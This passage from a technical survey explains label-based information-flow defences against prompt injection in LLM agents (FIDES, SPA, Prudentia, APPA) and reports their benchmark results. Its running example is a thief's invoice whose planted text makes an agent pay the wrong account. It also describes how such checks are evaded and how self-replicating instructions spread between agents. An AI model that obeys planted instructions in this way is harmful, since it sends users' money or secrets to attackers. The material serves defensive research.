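FIDES lets the planner specify the format of the quarantined model's answer, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text. Constrained decoding enforces the format by preventing the model from producing any token that doesn't fit. Even if planted text controls the model completely, the model can only answer a yes-or-no question with yes or no.

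FIDES adds the format to the answer's label and orders formats by how much information they can carry:

yes or no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice from a list of eight at most three. Free text has no such limit and can contain an instruction, such as an order to mail out the customer list. A policy can therefore let the planner take consequential actions after reading an untrusted yes or no, but block those actions once the planner has read untrusted free text.

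In the office, the quarantined model could pick the invoice's sender from a list of the 40 approved suppliers, an answer that carries at most 5.3 bits. Code would then look up that supplier's account in the company's records, so the thief's account number would never reach the payment tool. The developer would need a policy that explicitly accepts a choice from this list. Otherwise the account number from the records would also count as untrusted, because the lookup depended on the invoice.

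The attacker can still control the answer, as in branch steering. Limiting the number of bits restricts what an attacker can communicate, but not how much a wrong answer can cost. If a false yes triggers a $5,000 payment, the company loses that money because of a single bit.

Several small answers can together carry a lot of information. Twenty yes-or-no answers have about a million possible combinations, and an attacker who can predict the questions may be able to choose among them. A policy applied to each answer separately would not prevent this. A single answer can also carry a lot of information, even in a strict format. An account number has a fixed length and uses only certain characters, but an attacker can still supply any account.

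### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would complete it whatever the data is. Forwarding the latest three emails to a colleague is an example, because the agent always fetches three emails and sends them. Sending a summary of those emails is also data-independent. The quarantined model has to read the emails to write the summary, but the planner doesn't need to see the summary.

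In a data-dependent task, the right actions vary with the data. Suppose an employee asks the agent to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. A planner that never reads any results has the same information whether or not there is a request, so whatever it does will be wrong in one of the two cases. Such a planner can reliably complete only data-independent tasks.

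FIDES handles the meeting request with two queries to the quarantined model. The first checks whether there is a request and returns a yes or no, which the planner reads. If the answer is yes, the second extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool.

CaMeL can also handle this task, but a FIDES planner can read the whole email if a short answer isn't enough. Doing so makes its context untrusted, so it can no longer make payments. That works well when the employee only wants to discuss the email, but not when they ask the planner to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file.

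### What the checks guarantee

If the policy requires trusted decisions, the agent can't make a consequential tool call from a context that contains untrusted text, apart from any short answers the policy accepts. This holds however persuasive the text is, because the model doesn't perform the check. Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the models, the system messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The guarantee therefore covers attackers who tamper with the data that tools read, but not malicious tool descriptions.

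The labels also have to be correct, which may be harder to ensure in a real company. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, explain that a trusted component outside the model must assign labels based on where the data came from. If the label depended on what the text looked like, an attacker could write text that earned a better label. For the same reason, if a developer marks a document as trusted because an injection detector found nothing, the guarantee is only as good as the detector.

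Bhattarai and Vu claim only to prevent actions and data flows that the policy forbids, even when the labels are correct. An agent authorised to send email can still send a harmful message, and a model can misinterpret a request even when there is no attacker.

Confidentiality labels can also prevent accidental leaks. In an example from Bhattarai and Vu, an assistant shared by a research group stores one member's experimental methods in common notes. When another member asks what the group is doing, the assistant summarises the notes and reveals unpublished work. If the methods had kept a label listing who could read them, a policy check could have blocked that answer.

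FIDES's formal guarantee for secrets, called explicit secrecy, covers data the agent sends directly but not what an observer can infer from its choices. Suppose the agent visits a supplier's public website only if a confidential shortlist includes that supplier. The supplier could learn from its visitor log that it was on the shortlist, even though the agent sent no secret text. Preventing all such inferences would rule out almost any visible action after the agent read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

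*The LLMbda Calculus* criticises this choice because an attacker may be able to make such leaks efficient. It also points out that the formal guarantee assumes a model that always gives the same output for the same input, while real models usually involve some randomness. This affects the proof more than the policy checks, which run before every tool call whatever the model outputs.

### Results on AgentDojo

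AgentDojo, the benchmark that several of these studies use, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. It pairs each ordinary task with attack goals from the same setting and plants attack text in data that the agent will read. Costa and colleagues used an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. They compared the basic planner with FIDES and with a planner that uses variables but can't read them or call a quarantined model.

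These are the results for GPT-4o. The completion rates are averages across the four settings with no attack present.

| Planner | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

Policy checks stopped every attack in the benchmark. Without them, FIDES was vulnerable because its planner could read untrusted text and then take any action. The variables-only planner, which never reads untrusted text, let no attacks through even without checks, although the paper's summary describes every planner as vulnerable without them. However, it completes fewer than half the tasks.

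The zeros depend partly on how the researchers counted. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with checks, which the researchers removed after inspection. Across all the planners, they removed cases where the policy had blocked the action, where it had allowed the action as harmless, or where planted text changed only what the agent wrote. One attack of the last kind makes a travel assistant recommend a particular place. FIDES labels that recommendation as untrusted but doesn't prevent it, and a travel company might well consider the attack successful.

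The labels were also unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, so no attack could arrive through a field with the wrong label. This is a fair test of the enforcement code but not of how well a company would label its own data.

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. With checks off, FIDES's extra steps made it complete fewer tasks than the basic planner, by 6.3 points with o1 and 23.7 points with GPT-4o. The paper's opening summary mentions only the smaller drop. For a developer adding all of FIDES to an unprotected agent, the relevant change with o1 is a drop from about 84 to 61 percent of tasks completed.

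The researchers classify 26 of the 97 tasks as needing only variables, 51 as also needing a quarantined model, and 20 as data-dependent. Most of the data-dependent tasks are in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks these as intended. GPT-4o also failed some tasks by confusing variable names or reading untrusted data unnecessarily.

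Other tasks succeeded by luck. One asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the amounts but not the descriptions, which were in variables. It judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password, which AgentDojo counted as a success. The policy classed the decision as trusted, even though the agent hadn't read the descriptions it needed to make it.

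Constrained decoding was off in these tests because most of the tasks didn't need it. The results therefore don't show how safely an agent can act on untrusted yes-or-no answers.

Both models date from 2024. Newer ones resist planted instructions much better, but *Language-Based Agent Control* notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. Microsoft advises developers to assume that anything an agent can do for its user could also happen through an attack or a model's mistake. This advice still applies to better models, which also seem to lose less from FIDES's restrictions.

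### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

An agent can ask a person to approve a blocked action, so a block doesn't have to end the task. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals per task, where k = 0 means the agent works alone. They also count the total approvals across all completed tasks.

The Prudentia agent adds three things to FIDES. The planner knows the policies and the current label of its context, so it can look for a plan that avoids blocked actions. It has to explain why it needs a variable before reading it. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted.

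The table gives AgentDojo results for GPT-5. The basic agent without labels asks for approval before every consequential action, and the others ask only when an action fails a policy check.

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic without labels | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
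| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Labels made the basic agent more independent without reducing the number of tasks it could complete. Knowing the policies helped even more, but only if the model could use that knowledge. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5 percent of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3 percent for FIDES.

Prudentia also did well on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Planted text diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 percent of tests, depending on the model and site. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The tasks were easy for this design, though, because posting a comment or upvoting a post doesn't require the planner to read anything untrusted.

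Endorsement can save many interruptions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But a mistaken endorsement has larger consequences than a mistaken approval of one action. If an employee endorses the thief's invoice, its account number becomes trusted, and the later payment passes the check without another request to the employee. A request to approve the payment would at least give the employee a chance to examine the account number.

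Kolluri and colleagues didn't test whether people make this mistake. They assumed that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop those that came from an attack, and they left the design of the approval screen to future work. Their approval counts measure how often the agent interrupts someone, so the counts are good evidence of convenience but not of how safely people respond.

The extra planning takes more computing. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost about 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. Prudentia cost about ten times as much as the basic agent, but it is still cheap if it saves an employee even a few seconds.

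### Memory that keeps its labels

Many assistants save information between requests. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example similar to the office's. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember the details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice from the day before. If the agent saved an attacker's account number without its label, nothing would mark the number as untrusted on Tuesday.

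SPA saves each value with its label. The next day's planner receives only a description of the value, such as "payment details from the Acme invoice". The planner that requested the value wrote this description before any tool ran, so the invoice couldn't influence the wording. When the next day's plan retrieves the account number, the number is still labelled untrusted.

Like CaMeL, SPA writes a complete plan for each request before running any tools. Ordinary code then checks all the labels in the plan and rejects the whole plan if any tool call breaks a rule. If only a message to the user breaks a rule, the code removes the forbidden part and shows the rest. The planner can't retry after a rejection, because it might keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed. SPA also covers some of the indirect influence that FIDES leaves out. If untrusted data decides whether a step runs, the code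 treats that step as untrusted too.

Every value passed to a tool must meet that tool's minimum trust level. Tuesday's payment to the thief would fail if the payment tool required trusted input.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. They used AgentDojo and a new version of it, AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each task into two to five requests.

| Test | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks | Attack success without label checks | Attack success with label checks |
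|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Planning first had already stopped almost all the attacks, so the label checks had few left to prevent. The checks also nearly halved the number of completed tasks. In at least two of the remaining successes across several requests, AgentDojo wrongly counted the attack as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

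The comparison probably understates what labels contribute. The attack mostly plants instructions, which a fixed plan ignores, and rarely plants a plausible but false account number. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack is also a weak test of planted text that takes effect in a later request. Even when they let later planners read the saved values directly, only 0.6 percent of attacks succeeded.

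Hiding the saved values made them only a little harder to use. When a request needed a result that an earlier one had saved, its plan retrieved that result 95.4 percent of the time without label checks and 89.9 percent of the time with them.

An optional mode also hides the descriptions of installed tools, which FIDES has to trust. The planner describes the tools it needs, and the software looks for installed tools that match. About three quarters of the runs failed because the software couldn't find a match, so this protection isn't yet practical with the model tested.

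Most of the work that label checks blocked involved passing outside data to a tool that required more trusted data. Girrens and Wang suggest setting a separate trust requirement for each value a tool receives, or raising a value's label after an explicit check. In the office, the payment tool could accept an untrusted invoice reference but require a trusted account number. Ordinary code could mark an account number from an invoice as trusted if it matched the one on file for that supplier.

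## What labelling costs when many agents share the work

A label that stays on an account number from one day to the next protects the company, but if the label also stays on the agent that read the number, it can block unrelated work. Once an agent reads restricted data, everything it writes afterwards is restricted too, and so is everything written by the agents it informs. Researchers call this spread label creep.

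Label creep is older than AI agents. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, explain that systems which updated labels while a program ran were too restrictive for general use, because results ended up with labels too strict for their intended use. For ordinary programs, a compiler can reduce label creep by checking every path through the code in advance to find where a secret stops affecting the results. Nobody can yet analyze a language model this precisely, so FIDES labels a model's output according to everything in the model's context.

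Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much label creep a developer can avoid by rearranging the agents. Rearranging them reduced it, but even the best arrangement left many agents restricted.

### One invoice and four agents

Suppose the office assistant gains a fourth agent, a bookkeeper that files invoices. An employee asks the assistant to file today's invoice and to pay the office rent to the landlord's account, which is already on file. The payment tool works only if the payer's context is trusted. Only the bookkeeper needs the invoice.

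| Step | Untrusted agents if all messages go through the orchestrator | Untrusted agents if the reader can message the bookkeeper directly |
|---|---|---|
| The reader opens the invoice | Reader | Reader |
| The bookkeeper receives the invoice and files it | Reader, orchestrator, bookkeeper | Reader, bookkeeper |
| The orchestrator tells the payer to pay the rent | All four | Reader, bookkeeper |

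When the orchestrator relays the invoice, its own context becomes untrusted. Its next order to the payer makes the payer untrusted too, so the code blocks the rent payment. With a direct link, the orchestrator never receives the invoice, so the payment goes through. Paying the rent before opening the mail would also work, with or without the direct link.

The Wisconsin simulation uses sensitivity labels instead of trust labels, but they combine in the same way. If the reader opened a payroll file instead of an invoice, the same agents would become restricted in the same order, and the code might then block an email to someone outside the company.

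### A simulation without language models

Gregory and colleagues represented each task as a random graph of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. Most tests used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, divided at random among five agents. Some calls brought in sensitive data. An agent became permanently restricted if it made one of these calls, received restricted data or merely relayed it.

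The researchers compared these arrangements:

- **Mesh.** Every agent has a direct link to every other.
- **Star.** An added orchestrator relays all messages.
- **Hierarchy.** Two added managers and a supervisor relay the messages.
- **Ring.** Each agent has links to two neighbours.
- **Random.** Five networks have randomly chosen links, with a different probability of a link in each.

They also built an ideal network for each task, containing only the direct links the task needs. They measured loss as the share of tool calls that either bring in sensitive data or run in an already restricted agent. Excess loss is the amount by which a network's loss exceeds the ideal network's. In the rent example, all three tool calls (opening, filing and paying) count as lost when the orchestrator relays the invoice, and two count with the direct link, so the excess is 33 percentage points.

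### Fewer relays, less loss

With four sensitive calls per task, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh matched the ideal network. In a task of 20 calls, 5 points is one extra restricted call. At least four of those calls, or 20 percent, count as lost in any arrangement, because the loss includes the calls that bring in the sensitive data. The amount of sensitive data a task needs therefore affects the loss more than how the agents are connected, though the excess grew as tasks got longer.

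Networks with a higher density (the share of possible links that exist) tended to have less loss. The rank correlation between density and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. The correlation is strong but based on only nine networks.

Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 also reduced the loss, because the work was spread over more separate contexts. But a mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so the number to monitor rises from 10 to 190. A star needs only one link per agent, or 20 links for 20 agents, but its excess loss mostly grew as agents were added.

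Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparse random network as a compromise. If each possible link has a 30 percent chance of existing, the network has, on average, 70 percent fewer links than a mesh. That saving isn't possible with five agents, because it would leave only three links, and connecting five agents takes at least four. The network they tested had seven of the ten possible links, a saving of 30 percent. With 20 agents, the average would be 57 links, which is usually enough to connect them all.

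Putting the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the total loss in every arrangement. The office assistant already does this for untrusted data, since only the reader agent opens mail. The benefit was smaller in arrangements that rely on relays, because the relaying agents still became restricted. Giving one agent access to all the confidential files also creates a security risk, because an attacker who takes control of that agent can get them all at once.

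### Direct links are also routes for an attack

Direct links keep labels from spreading, but each one is another trust boundary. In the star, a developer can put the checks at the orchestrator, which handles every message. If the reader can message the bookkeeper directly, that link needs its own checks. The developer has to weigh least privilege, which means removing every link that isn't needed, against label creep, which extra links reduce because fewer agents relay data.

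Extra links can also help a planted instruction spread. The arithmetic is the same as on a shared message board. In a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, a self-replicating instruction sent to every neighbour needs a success rate above 50 percent per message to keep spreading. In a mesh of 20 agents, where each has 19 neighbours, the threshold falls to about 5.3 percent. *Topology Matters* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which fully connected networks of agents were particularly vulnerable to spreading attacks.

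The ideal network avoids much of this conflict, because it has every direct link the task needs and no others. But that network differs from task to task. A system that plans before it reads anything could work out the links from the plan and have ordinary code open them for that task only. An agent that chooses its next step as it goes can't know in advance all the links it will need.

### What the simulation can't show

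The simulation can't show how many tasks real agents would fail to finish. It counts every call made by a restricted agent as lost, but a real policy would still allow many of those calls, such as looking up a date. It also assigns tools at random, whereas developers usually group related ones. And it samples many possible orders for the steps instead of choosing a good one, such as paying the rent before opening the mail. All three choices probably make the loss look larger than it would be in a well-designed system.

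The simulation also assumes that an agent reads whatever it relays. FIDES's variables and multi-CaMeL's data channel both let an agent relay data without reading it. The star's 5-point disadvantage therefore comes from an orchestrator that reads everything, and a developer may be able to avoid most of it by using either method, without adding any links.

On the security side, the simulation counts links and treats them all alike, although a link to the agent that makes payments is more dangerous than one to an agent that books meeting rooms. The number of links also cannot predict how real models will behave. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with real language-model agents and no attacker. Protected information reached agents outside the original exchange in 0 to 52.2 percent of cases, depending on how the agents were arranged. The smallest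 arrangement had only the original two agents, so its rate had to be zero. But with the arrangement held fixed, switching to another software framework changed the amount of leakage by a factor of 150, so a developer who counts links but ignores the framework could badly misjudge the risk.

### Declassification and endorsement

Even an ideal network restricts the agents that need the data. The payer eventually has to act on an invoice, and no arrangement of links will make the invoice trusted. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that, in its own labelling system, once an agent's label is too restrictive for an action, nothing else the agent reads can make that action permissible. Either somebody has to make an exception, or the agent has to avoid taking in the restricted data.

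Declassification is an exception that allows secret data to be released, such as when a confidential contract is sent to an outside accountant. Endorsement is an exception that allows untrusted data to be accepted for a stated purpose. For example, an employee could phone a supplier to confirm the new account number on an invoice, then endorse that number for payments to the supplier. The rest of the invoice would stay untrusted.

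In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for releasing secrets by what may be released, who may release it, where in the system, and when. A rule that covers only one of these can fail. Suppose a shop may record four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase, but nobody controls which four. An attacker who chooses different digits each time gets the full 16-digit number in four purchases.

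The same questions apply to endorsement. In the office, the rule could cover one account number (what) and require the employee who manages supplier records (who) to approve it in the payment software (where) after a phone call to the number on file (when).

### Who may make an exception

For secrets, one established answer is that the data's owner, named on the label, should decide. Ownership is less helpful for endorsement. The supplier owns the claim about its bank account, but the company loses the money if the claim is false, so the company should decide whether to believe it.

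An attacker shouldn't be able to trigger the exception, no matter who decides on it. Under the rules in *The LLMbda Calculus*, a value stays untrusted if untrusted data led the program to endorse it. An attacker therefore couldn't make an invoice trusted by adding text that persuades the orchestrator to endorse it. Endorsing data also can't make it less secret, so nobody can release a confidential file by declaring it accurate.

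APPA limits each exception to one exact tool call. An authority, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, has a written mandate stating what it may approve. A manager's mandate might cover payments of up to $5,000 to new accounts. Each approval would cover one payment of a particular amount to a particular account. The agent's label would not change, so the next payment would need its own approval. An endorsement in Prudentia, by contrast, covers every later step. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether to release a secret often depends on the situation, and they think a person can judge that better one action at a time.

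APPA can also avoid the need for some exceptions by having the agent start a temporary copy of itself, which reads the untrusted text and returns an answer from a fixed set. Only the copy becomes restricted. As with FIDES's short answers, planted text can still make the copy choose a false answer, so the developer has to decide whether the original may act on it. In the designers' own tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The true success rate for attacks like those could still be as high as about 0.2 percent, and an attacker who had studied the system might do better.

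### Why a language model is a doubtful judge

People tire of approving exceptions, so developers may want a model to do it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other organisations, argues against relying on a model for this. Unlike a policy check in ordinary code, a model's judgement has no precise specification to test it against, and an attacker can write text to exploit its mistakes. In the office, the model approving exceptions would read the same polite notice about a change of bank that had already convinced the reader and the orchestrator.

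A model can still help in a smaller role. In *SafeFlow* (2026), it can point to passages that bear on a decision but can't authorise a release by itself. *Agent libOS* (2026) lets classifiers block an action or refer it for further review, but not approve one. These limits make sense because a wrong refusal usually causes a delay, while a wrong approval may send out money or secrets that can't be recovered. APPA, however, allows a model to approve actions within its mandate, so a developer should assume that an attacker could obtain anything the mandate covers.

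Some decisions don't need a judge because code can look up who may receive what. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that hides a protected value only from agents that aren't entitled to it. Their filter preserved 94.1 percent of the permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5 percent for a filter that hid every protected value it found. It also cut forbidden disclosures from 96.7 to 29.25 percent. Nearly all the remaining leaks happened because the detector hadn't recognised the value as protected, so the filter never applied its rule about recipients. A label attached when the data enters the system would avoid that failure.

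### Labels that measure influence

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also proposes reducing label creep by replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones, which would estimate how much information an output contains about each labelled input. The label might then show that the order to pay the rent contains almost no information about the invoice, even if the orchestrator had read the invoice, so the code could allow the order.

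One way to estimate influence is to remove or alter an input and see whether the agent's proposed action changes. Without the invoice, the orchestrator would still order the rent payment but not the payment to the thief. Each test requires running the model again, and a few tests can't cover everything an attacker might write. The paper presents graded labels as a direction for research, not as a working defence.

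Graded labels would also need a threshold below which the code ignores an outsider's influence, but the amount of influence is a poor guide to the harm it can do. In a 200-word order to pay a supplier, a thief might have supplied only the account number. If the label measured only the amount of influence, the order could count as almost entirely trustworthy. The code would still need a separate rule that the account number must come from a trusted source.
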